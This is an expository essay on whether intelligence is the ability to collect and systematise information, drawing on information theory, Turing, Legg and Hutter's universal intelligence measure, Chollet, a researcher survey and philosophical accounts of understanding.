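# Is intelligence the ability to collect and systematise information, and what does understanding add?

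## The question and the words it turns on

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have associated it with learning, planning, abstraction and problem-solving, among other things. One proposal tries to cover most of these by defining intelligence as the ability to collect and systematise information. A child uses this ability to sort animals into kinds, and a doctor uses it to recognise a dozen symptoms as signs of one disease. If the proposal is right, a machine that collects and systematises information well is intelligent in the full sense of the word.

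The definition is appealing partly because it is neutral. It doesn't mention brains, bodies or consciousness, so it applies in the same way to a bee, a person and a computer. It also has roots in cognitive science. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the field grew up in the second half of the twentieth century around the idea of the mind as a system that represents, manipulates and transforms information, and that the first digital computers inspired its early models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google scientist and the author of *What Is Intelligence?*, has recently proposed a bolder version. According to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article in the Greek outlet Liberal.gr, he holds that prediction is the basic principle of intelligence and may be all there is to it. In his view, even a bacterium predicts the events that affect its survival. He therefore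 counts today's AI as real intelligence, though he knows that few mainstream authors agree.

Those who reject the definition think it leaves out what matters most, though they disagree about what that is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for a system that can do a task without understanding any of it. In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with the philosopher Tim Crane, Arnold (2026) restates Crane's argument that having a mind partly means being an organism with a point of view, and that it is hard to find a single point of view in a program that answers hundreds of thousands of people at once. Sasha Mudd argues that skill at reaching goals is different from asking which goals deserve our allegiance, according to Downes (2026), who summarises and disagrees with her essay in a piece that shares its title, *Why real intelligence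 is something more than optimisation*.

### Storing, ordering and using

If intelligence is the ability to collect and systematise information, the systematising must matter more than the collecting, because a hard disk stores more than any person could remember and nobody calls it intelligent. In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983) argued that systematising information means losing some of it. A program that recognises the letter A has to discard the size, slant and colour of each particular A to give the same output for all of them. In Dretske's view, a computer that merely passed along whatever it received would recognise nothing, because it would not respond to what the different inputs have in common.

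The same holds for people. If you glance around a well-lit room with 28 people in plain view, your visual experience contains the information that there are 28, but you do not come to believe it because you had no time to count. Dretske guessed that a two-year-old's experience is as rich as an adult's, but the child lacks the capacity to turn that experience into reliable beliefs, for instance to see a flower as a daisy.

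Using information is a further step beyond collecting and systematising it. A library catalogue orders its contents very well but does nothing with that order. Beliefs, by contrast, combine with desires and fears to guide behaviour, as when a driver sees that the tank is almost empty and stops for fuel. A definition based only on collecting and systematising would count the catalogue as intelligent, which is one reason why the formal definitions of intelligence in AI research centre on use, or success.

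### Two senses of "information"

The word "information" is as slippery as "intelligence", and it has at least two senses that lead to very different versions of the claim.

The statistical sense of information comes from Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), the founding paper of information theory. Shannon wanted to know how much a telegraph or telephone line can carry. He treated a message as a selection from a set of possible messages, and measured information by how far the selection narrows the possibilities. Learning which of $N$ equally likely possibilities occurred yields $\log_2 N$ bits, so a switch with two positions gives one bit and the throw of a die gives $\log_2 6$, about 2.6. When the chances are unequal, an outcome of probability $p$ yields $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rarer outcomes yield more. By Shannon's figures, E makes up 12% of the letters in ordinary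 English and W 2%, so an E yields about 3.1 bits and a W about 5.6, if one ignores the letters around them.

Shannon's theory of information leaves out meaning, which he called "irrelevant to the engineering problem". In *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, Weaver's preface to the theory, he concluded that a message full of meaning and one of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information.

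The semantic sense concerns content: what a signal is about, and whether things are as the signal indicates. Suppose a fuel gauge has two positions, "empty" and "not empty", and that both are equally likely. A reading is worth one bit, and so is the toss of a coin. But the gauge tells the driver something about the tank, and the coin tells him nothing about it. Dretske tried to capture the difference without bringing in a mind to interpret the signal. In his definition, a signal $r$ carries the information that $s$ is $F$ when

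$$P(s \text{ is } F \mid r, k) = 1 \quad\text{while}\quad P(s \text{ is } F \mid k) < 1,$$

where $k$ stands for whatever the receiver already knows. The reading carries the information that there is fuel in the tank because, given the reading, there is certain to be some.

Dretske deliberately required certainty for a signal to carry information. If you draw a ball blindly from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones, you do not know that it is red, however good the odds. One objection is that nothing in real life is certain, since even a gauge's spring might break, and so no signal ever carries any information. Dretske replied that we always measure information against background conditions that we hold fixed, such as the spring working. He admitted that the choice of background is partly pragmatic, a significant concession for someone who wanted information to be an objective commodity.

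His definition also requires information to be true, so false information is not a kind of information, just as a decoy duck is not a kind of duck. In contrast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, who built the first detailed theory of semantic information in 1952, let false sentences carry information and accepted the odd result that a self-contradiction carries the most. Luciano Floridi later restored the truth requirement to avoid that result. But a false statement can be more useful than a true one. A caterer for an event with 200 guests is better off with the false forecast "201" than with the true one "between 100 and 200". A broader definition is more convenient for discussing machines, because programs that produce text produce plenty of true and false statements. It treats semantic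 information as content that is about something and can be true or false.

If intelligence is the systematising of information in Shannon's sense, then a program that compresses files has some intelligence, whatever the files contain. The claim is stronger if information is meant in the semantic sense, because the system must then stand in some relation to the things its information is about. Dretske thought this relation was common, even among simple devices. In his view, thermometers and radios already have a trace of what philosophers call intentionality, the property of being about something, and we differ from them in how elaborately we process, encode and use the information we receive.

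### What a language model is

The machines at the centre of the current dispute descend from a demonstration in Shannon's paper. He generated imitation English by choosing letters at random, then by their frequency in real text, then by the letters that came before them. Finally he chose whole words, each according to how often it follows the previous one. The result is gibberish with patches of sense, such as "attack on an English writer that the character of this". Shannon concluded that a sufficiently complex process of this kind could represent a real language satisfactorily.

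A language model is a much more complex process of this kind, a program that developers train to predict the next piece of text. These pieces, called tokens, may be words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers, each of which adjusts them based on the earlier text. The list for "bat" may begin with features of both the animal and the sport, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. The model then assigns a probability to every possible next token. In training, developers run the model over huge quantities of text, much of it from the internet, and an automatic procedure adjusts its billions of internal settings to make the token that actually came next more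 probable. Developers do not program in the rules of grammar. They then train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers, and on the judgements of human raters. Models that their makers call reasoning models are also trained to work through a problem in intermediate text before answering.

Some people credit language models' test results to linguistic and cognitive capacities like our own, and others to shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a survey in *Philosophy Compass*, traces this disagreement to much older ones about the nature of language and cognition. More test results alone would not settle it, as a toy example shows.

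### The table and the formula

Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, describe two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observed distances for particular times. EQUATION computes Newton's formula $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$, where $t$ is the time and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP at the times the table covers. On a hypothetical test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%.

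Two scientists, also invented, look at these results. Dr Benchmark says that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects because it did better. Dr Decode says that EQUATION does, because its inner workings capture something about how objects fall. They agree on every fact, but Dr Benchmark thinks a good score is at least part of what understanding is, while Dr Decode thinks it is indirect evidence of understanding, as a fever is of an illness.

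Chen and colleagues sort the possible positions into two core accounts and two extra requirements that one can add to either core.

Dr Decode holds a *model-based account*, on which understanding consists in having the right internal structure. EQUATION explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains only pairs of numbers. But a system can have the right structure without using it properly. If a brain scan showed that someone's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person regularly misapplied it, most of us would hesitate to say that they understood it.

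That hesitation favours an *ability-based account*, on which understanding is the ability to do certain things. Dr Benchmark's verdict does not follow from this account, though. Suppose both programs are asked about a fall of 2.5 seconds, and the table has entries only for whole seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. Once the test includes times that are not in the table, the ability-based account also favours EQUATION. The account's weak point is that it has to infer ability from performance. If EQUATION does well on falls in a vacuum, does it understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects in a vacuum? No finite list of tests can settle this, so researchers who care about abilities often end up looking inside the system. Test scores are also misleading when developers have tuned a system to the test.

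The first extra requirement is the right *causal history*. When an image-recognition program sorts a picture into "class 949", the label concerns strawberries because the people who labelled the training pictures were labelling strawberries. LOOK-UP does rather well by this standard if its entries are real measurements, since these tie it directly to real falls, air resistance included. But on that basis it could understand only those falls, not gravity.

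The other requirement is *felt experience*. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from the philosopher Stephen Turner, a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that the girl does not know what love is. She means that her daughter has not felt love, not that she misunderstands the word. Experience does not distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION, but it may explain part of the appeal of John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about a man who answers messages in Chinese by following a rule book. There is no widely accepted way to measure experience. Chen and colleagues also doubt that understanding consists of experience. Perhaps only someone who has loved can build an inner model of love, in which case the understanding is the model.

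### Which system, and of what

None of these accounts can give an answer until the question is made more specific. Chen and colleagues insist on the form "Does S understand T?", with a definite system S and a definite target T. "Do language models understand language?" specifies neither. T might be the meanings of words or the syntax of English. S might be the whole class of language models, one trained model, or that model with access to the internet or a person's hints. S might even be the model and the person together, just as one can ask whether the scientific community understands something that no single scientist does. Success at one of these levels need not carry over to another.

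Chen and colleagues do not say which account is correct, and their framework cannot show that Dr Decode is right and Dr Benchmark wrong. This could be seen as turning a deep question into a choice of definition, but they argue that the choice has practical consequences and should depend on the purpose. For a tool, performance may be all that matters. Someone who studies a chess program to learn why its strategies win has reason to care about its internal structure. For an artificial therapist, history and experience plausibly matter more, and people who agree on all the test results may still disagree about whether to let it treat patients.

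### The views and what hangs on them

There are five competing views of intelligence and understanding. The first is that intelligence is information processing and nothing more. The second requires a grasp of how things depend on one another, which EQUATION has to some degree and LOOK-UP lacks. Searle and his followers argue that symbols alone carry no meaning, however skilfully a program rearranges them. Defenders of embodiment hold that a mind needs a body that senses and acts. Finally, some philosophers take understanding to mean being responsive to reasons and truth, so that someone who understands a claim can justify it and accept correction.

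Two disputes about the danger of advanced AI depend on which of these meanings is chosen. In the first, those who warn of the danger argue that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still pursue a goal that is ruinous for human beings. Some critics reply that the argument switches between two meanings of "intelligence": skill at finding means to a given goal, and the broader human ability that includes reflecting on the goal itself, which is the sense Mudd has in mind. The second dispute is whether a machine that understands nothing could be dangerous. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, maintains in its textbook that a system need not be conscious to cause harm, since consciousness does not affect its ability to take dangerous actions. It is less obvious that the same is true of understanding, because a machine with no grasp of how things depend on one another might also be bad at carrying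 out a plan.

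## Intelligence as the processing of information

If intelligence is the processing of information, it shouldn't matter what does the processing. The classic argument for this is in the English mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing asked whether machines can think, but refused to answer by studying how people use the word "think", because that would settle the matter by something like a Gallup poll. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and has to work out which is which. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes.

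The typed messages separate a player's intellectual abilities from its physical ones, so the machine doesn't lose for lacking skin or a voice. Turing thought the machine's material was just as irrelevant. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose computer with only mechanical parts. Modern computers are electrical, and the nervous system partly is too, but Turing called this a very superficial similarity because Babbage's engine could in principle have done the same work. He thought people comparing brains with computers should look for "mathematical analogies of function" instead.

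Turing supported this with a result about computers. One example is a machine with a wheel that clicks round through three positions, a lever that can hold it still, and a lamp that lights in one of the positions. A short table describes the machine completely by giving, for each position of wheel and lever, the next position and whether the lamp is on. A computer with this table can predict every flash. The same is true of any machine with a finite number of distinct states, so one computer with enough storage, speed and the right program can imitate all of them. Turing admitted that the nervous system is not such a machine, because it varies continuously and a tiny change in a nerve impulse may have large effects, but he argued that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. A computer can't predict exactly what a continuous calculating device will print when asked for π, but it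 can choose among 3.13, 3.14 and 3.15 with suitable probabilities, which would make the two hard to tell apart by their answers.

Philosophers later developed the thought about function into functionalism, the view that what a mental state does, not what it is made of, makes it the state it is. For a functionalist, a driver's belief that the tank is almost empty is whatever state a low reading on the fuel gauge normally produces in him and that, together with his wish to get home, makes him stop for fuel. Anything with a state that plays this role has the belief, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Functionalism alone does not show that the mind is an information processor, since digestion also has a function and computers cannot digest food. The argument needs a further premise, that everything a belief or a thought does consists of taking in, transforming and using information. Most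 of the later disagreement is about that premise.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson objected that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knows that it has written it. Turing answered that, by this standard, nobody could know that anyone else thinks either. In practice we rely on something like an oral exam, which teachers use to check whether a student understands a subject or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day and not a spring day. The machine answers that "spring" wouldn't scan, and that "winter" would scan but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If a machine could keep this up, Turing doubted that Jefferson would still call it an easy contrivance.

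### Symbols that do something

Turing's argument leaves open what kind of processing produces intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, offered an answer in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). They describe a *physical symbol system*, a machine that contains physical patterns called symbols, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy those expressions. Any general-purpose computer fits this description.

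They also explained how a symbol can stand for something. An expression *designates* an object if having the expression lets the system act on the object or adjust its own behaviour to it. A file name designates a file because the computer can use the name to open or change it. This account deliberately went beyond formal logic, which treats symbols as meaningless tokens, and beyond Shannon's theory. It gives symbols a kind of meaning without requiring anyone to interpret them.

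Newell and Simon's *physical symbol system hypothesis* holds that a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action, meaning action of about the scope we see in people. "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence, including people, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. Newell and Simon presented this as a claim about nature that could be false. They compared it to the germ theory of disease, which gave doctors a kind of cause to look for even though many diseases have other causes.

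Language models make it harder to assess whether symbol systems are necessary for intelligence. They run on ordinary computers, which are symbol systems, but the hypothesis is that intelligence comes from how the symbols are organised. The lists of numbers inside a language model are not obviously symbols in this sense, and nobody wrote the processes that transform them. If such a model showed general intelligence, defenders of the hypothesis would have to identify symbols in those numbers.

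### A formula for intelligence

Newell and Simon said that we measure a system's intelligence by how well it achieves stated ends when its task varies and becomes difficult. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expressed a similar idea mathematically. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

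In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. We train dogs in the same way, since we can't explain the trick to the dog but can give it a treat when it gets the trick right. Almost any game or problem fits this format if the reward arrives for winning or solving it. The agent's score, which they call its universal intelligence, is

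$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

$\pi$ is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat purely as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of events. $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the expected total reward of $\pi$ in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so simple environments count for far more than complex ones.

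There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. We prefer 10 because its rule is simpler, and 10 counts as correct on intelligence tests.

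To see how the score works, suppose there are only three environments. In the first two, the agent presses a left or a right button in each round. A successful press earns 1/2 in round one, 1/4 in round two, 1/8 in round three and so on, for a total of at most 1. In "Steady", the left button always succeeds. In "Alternating", the first press always succeeds, and each later press succeeds if it differs from the one before. The third environment is a game of chess, in which a win earns 1.

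One agent, the specialist, wins 90% of its chess games but always presses the right button, so it earns nothing in Steady and only the first 1/2 in Alternating. The other agent, the learner, can't play chess. It presses right first, then repeats any press that succeeded and switches after any that failed. In Steady it misses the first reward and gets all the rest, which total 1/2. In Alternating it succeeds in every other round, for a total of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3. No program can compute $K$ in general, so the complexities below are stipulated, and realistic ones would be much larger.

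| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Specialist's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Alternating | 3 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 0.9 | 0 |

The specialist scores $\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{1024} \cdot 0.9 \approx 0.063$. The learner scores $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac12 + \tfrac18 \cdot \tfrac23 + 0 \approx 0.208$, more than three times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, has very low universal intelligence, below that of a simple program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward.

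This result depends on the weights, since without them the specialist would beat the learner by 1.4 to about 1.17. The weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. If this language has a built-in command for chess, so that chess has complexity 1, Steady 3 and Alternating 4, the specialist scores about 0.48 and the learner about 0.10. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the reference machine can reorder agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the machine is simple, but they admit that nobody has found an elegant way to choose the machine.

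Others reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to motivate the formula. The use of a single score is also open to dispute. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard distinguish researchers who see intelligence as one universal capacity, measurable in every system, from those who see many context-dependent capacities that no single measure can capture. Legg and Hutter's formula clearly fits the first view.

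The formula is also hard to use. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the score can be computed only asymptotically, so a practical test has to approximate it. Legg and Hutter suggested using randomly generated programs as environments and weighting the results by program length. They were not sure that people would do especially well, because much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input, and some learning algorithms might beat us across all computable environments. A critic could conclude that the formula doesn't measure what we normally mean by intelligence. Legg and Hutter can reply that a measure meant to cover all machines need not favour humans.

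### Prediction and compression

For Legg and Hutter, the perfect agent by this measure is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised by extending the work of Ray Solomonoff, who developed a general theory of prediction in the 1960s. Solomonoff's predictor considers every program that could have produced the data so far, gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length, and combines their weighted predictions of what comes next. Given 2, 4, 6, 8, the short program that doubles the place number gets more weight than the long one that gives 58 as the next number. AIXI predicts its environment in the same way, works out how much reward each possible course of action is likely to bring, and chooses the best. No computer could run AIXI, but it shows why many people in this tradition think that prediction is the core of intelligence. An agent that can predict the results of its actions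 can choose among them by comparing the total reward each is likely to bring.

Prediction is equivalent to compression. A good code records an outcome of probability $p$ in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, which is Shannon's measure of its information. If a program gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1/8, recording the word takes 3 bits, and if it gives that word 1/1024, recording it takes 10. So a program that predicts a text better can store it in less space. Developers train language models to assign a higher probability to the actual next token, which amounts to training them to compress text.

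A falling ball illustrates the link between compression and grasping a pattern. Suppose someone drops a ball in a vacuum and records the total distance it has fallen, to the nearest millimetre, every two thousandths of a second for two seconds. That makes 1,000 distances, from 0 to about 19,600 millimetres. Storing each one takes 15 bits, because 14 bits allow only 16,384 values, so the whole table takes 15,000 bits. The times don't need to be stored because they are evenly spaced.

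The measurements can instead be stored as the formula $d = \tfrac12 g t^2$ and the difference between each measurement and the formula's prediction. A program for the formula might take 60 characters, or roughly 500 bits. If the measurements are never more than 7 millimetres off, each error has one of 15 values and fits into 4 bits. The total is 500 + 4,000 = 4,500 bits, less than a third of the size of the table, and the formula and errors together restore every measurement exactly. With 10,000 measurements of the same precision, the table would need 150,000 bits and the formula with its errors 40,500.

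The count also shows when a more complicated theory is justified. Suppose the ball falls through air, and the simple formula is now off by up to 20 centimetres, so that each error takes 8 bits. The total rises to 8,500 bits. A term for air resistance might add 300 bits to the program but bring the errors back down to 4 bits each, reducing the total to 4,800. A term that only fitted a few chance errors would add more bits to the program than it saved on the errors. On this view, compressing data means finding its regularities and separating them from noise, which is a precise version of what "systematise" means. The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld has built an account of understanding on compression.

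Legg and Hutter describe Matt Mahoney's proposal to test machine intelligence with text compression instead of Turing's game. A program that compressed human conversation extremely well would be able to predict which replies are likely, and so could pass Turing's test. At the time, the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people, who can also draw on their knowledge of the world and follow an argument, needed about 1 bit. The Hutter Prize originally used 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, on the theory that compressing them very well requires a good model of the world as well as of English.

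The word "extremely" matters here because a moderately good compressor may contain little knowledge of the world. A program can save many bits by learning spelling, grammar and common phrases. The argument also concerns the limit of prediction and doesn't establish how near that limit a program must come before its predictions require anything we would call intelligence. Legg and Hutter add that it isn't clear whether a powerful compressor would easily translate into a general-purpose AI. A young child knows a lot about how to get by in the world, but very little of that knowledge would help to compress an encyclopedia.

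### Knowing a lot and learning fast

Some people who accept that intelligence is a matter of processing information still think that performance is the wrong measure of it. One is the AI researcher François Chollet, who argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is only the output of intelligence. With unlimited practice or unlimited built-in knowledge, developers can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but has little or no ability to go beyond them. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given its priors (what was built into it), its experience and how far the tasks differ from what it has met before.

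*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) expresses Chollet's definition of intelligence as the speed at which a system acquires a skill, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to do so. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a newly invented board game, one after 50 games and the other after 5 million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition, provided that it didn't start with more relevant knowledge. Deep Blue does badly on this measure too, because its skill at chess came from its engineers.

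The idea is older than AI. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, who called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, since the child learns faster but the adult can do more. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) observes that we call children gifted more often for learning fast than for being "walking encyclopedias".

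Legg and Hutter's formula rewards fast learning to some extent, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way. But it doesn't account for what the agent knew beforehand or how much computing it does. Legg and Hutter defend ignoring computation with a thought experiment: if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. Chollet's definition instead gives an agent less credit the more it relied on priors and experience. This fits intuition better, since we are less impressed by a student who gets top marks after seeing the questions.

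Defining intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills also has problems. If a surgeon stopped learning, her efficiency would fall to zero, but she would still be intelligent. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes this point about a related measure, the useful structure a system gains per unit of energy it dissipates while learning. This measure is zero for a trained system that no longer learns, but that doesn't mean the system has no intelligence. The remedy is to measure both what a system has accumulated and how fast it is adding to it.

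The definition is also hard to test. Chollet's ARC tests are abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorising, though AI systems now do far better on them than they used to. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that our sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that this efficiency is one sign of intelligence.

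### What researchers mean by the word

A poll can show which of these definitions comes closest to what researchers have in mind, though Turing thought it absurd to settle what "think" means with one. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) got complete answers from 303 researchers between November 2024 and January 2025. Many worked on language technology, others in fields such as machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive science. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, many of them dropping out just before the questions about intelligence. Respondents ticked the criteria relevant to their own use of "intelligence", and then those they thought language-model systems lacked.

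| Criterion | Relevant to intelligence | Lacking in current systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% | 44% |
| Solving familiar problems | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Understanding language | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Achieving goals | 55% | 32% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% | 43% |
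| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The top of the list looks more like Chollet's definition than like Newell and Simon's or Legg and Hutter's. Handling new kinds of situations comes first, while achieving goals gets little more than half the votes. Still, Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" also requires generalisation, and people who chose generalisation may have assumed some kind of goal. The choices hardly varied with field, occupation or seniority.

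Only 29% of respondents agreed that current language-model systems were intelligent, and about 40% thought that future systems of a similar kind would be. More respondents called ants intelligent than called the chatbots intelligent, but fewer said the same of amoebas. About 56% of students agreed that the systems were intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Respondents whose goal was to build intelligent technology were also more likely to agree. Asked which tests measure intelligence, 62% said that we have no adequate test, and 37% chose tests of generalisation, the most popular kind.

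The sample is limited because respondents volunteered and most were academics in Europe and North America. Several complained that intelligence comes in degrees, which the yes-or-no questions did not let them express. Their judgments of current systems apply to those of early 2025 at the latest, and are little evidence of how they would judge today's. Their criteria for intelligence are a better guide, since there is less reason for these to change with each new model.

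### What is left of "collect and systematise"

None of these definitions consists only of collecting and systematising information. For Legg and Hutter, neither a library nor its catalogue is intelligent, because a system must also be able to use its knowledge effectively for some purpose. They also criticise tests in which the subject only has to continue a sequence, because success in the world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

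The simpler definition can't fully specify good collecting without mentioning a goal, even if, as a defender could argue, goals and actions are easy to add. In AIXI, prediction is the difficult part, the environment supplies the goal, and choosing an action is arithmetic. But an agent's actions also determine what information it gets, and how much is worth collecting depends on what the agent wants and how long it has. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the explorer has 36 and the other agent about 90, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer has 936 and the other about 900.

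Chollet's objection is less damaging to the definition. "Collect" and "systematise" describe activities, so the definition is naturally read as being about how well a system carries them out, not how much it has stored. Someone who has memorised a large body of facts that another person organised has done none of the systematising.

Defining intelligence as the ability to collect and systematise information is in one respect stricter than Legg and Hutter's definition. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter call their approach "unabashedly functional", so they would consider such a table highly intelligent if it succeeded in a huge range of environments, however absurd its workings. But the table has compressed nothing, so anyone who identifies intelligence with systematising has reason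 to deny that it is intelligent. For this reason, some researchers would change Turing's test to require the machine to have a compressed representation of its subject.

Legg and Hutter treat understanding the same way. If it makes a measurable difference to what an agent can do in some environment, their score already includes it, because the score covers every computable environment. Otherwise, they don't see how anyone could define it.

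## Understanding as a grasp of how things depend on one another

Philosophers have gone further than Legg and Hutter in trying to define understanding. Most attempts since the late twentieth century start from the idea that to understand something is to see how its parts are connected. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), some scholars find the same idea in Plato and Aristotle. They think the Greek word *episteme*, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because Aristotle thought that a person who had *episteme* of something must also grasp its cause. On this view, what understanding adds to information is a grasp of how things depend on one another.

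People say they understand chemistry, or understand that a meeting starts at two, but most of the debate is about understanding *why* something is so, which differs most sharply from merely having information.

### A reason one can repeat but not use

In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a fire officer tells a man that faulty wiring burned down his house. The man's young son asks what happened, and his father gives him the same answer. The boy now has a true explanation from someone he has good reason to trust, and he can repeat it to his friends. But he has no idea how wires could start a fire, so he couldn't say whether switching off the electricity would have helped, or whether the neighbours should worry about their own old cables.

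Adults and machines can be in the same position. Big Questions Online's *What Is the Difference Between Knowledge and Understanding?* describes Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, as giving answers without grasping what makes them correct. Similarly, a person may know that Bach wrote fugues but be unable to tell a fugue from a waltz.

Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that what such people lack is a set of abilities. For her, someone who understands why the house burned down believes that faulty wiring was the reason and can also, in the right circumstances:

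1. follow another person's explanation of the fire;
2. explain it in their own words;
3. conclude, from the fact that the wiring was faulty, that a fire was likely;
4. draw the matching conclusion about a similar case, for instance that a barn with a gnawed power cable is at risk;
5. given the fire, name the wiring as the right explanation;
6. given a similar fire, find the right explanation for that one.

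The fourth and sixth abilities are the hardest to fake. The father could coach his son to say that worn insulation lets wires spark, and the boy would appear to explain the fire in his own words, but the coaching would not help him with the barn. Hills makes the same point about morality. You might accept on someone's word that giving to charity is right because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a vague sense of how the reason supports the conclusion.

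Emily Sullivan objects that ordinary knowledge requires abilities too. You know that a traffic light is red only if you would have got the colour right had it been green. Kareem Khalifa also thinks the abilities involved in understanding are nothing special, since scientists use them whenever they test one explanation against another. But you need good eyesight to find out the colour of the light, whereas Hills's abilities are things you can do with an explanation once you have it. The boy found out the cause of the fire in a good way, by asking his father, but he still can't do anything with the explanation.

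### What would have happened otherwise

According to Chen and colleagues, James Woodward's test of whether someone sees how things are connected is whether they can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?"

Suppose that the fire needed three things: worn insulation, current in the cable, and dry timber touching it. Let $W$, $C$ and $T$ stand for these, each with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent. Whether there is a fire, $F$, is then

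$$F = W \times C \times T,$$

and on the night all three were 1. The father can change any value and work out the result. If he had switched the electricity off at the mains, $C$ would have been 0 and so would $F$. If he had painted the house green, nothing in the formula would have changed, and the house would have burned all the same. Stephen Grimm argues that this kind of map of dependences requires a mind that can move with it, by anticipating which changes matter and which don't. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one that she has never seen before for the same reason. EQUATION, the program that computes Newton's formula, has a little of this, because anyone can put the Moon's weaker gravity into the formula, while LOOK-UP's table has no place for it.

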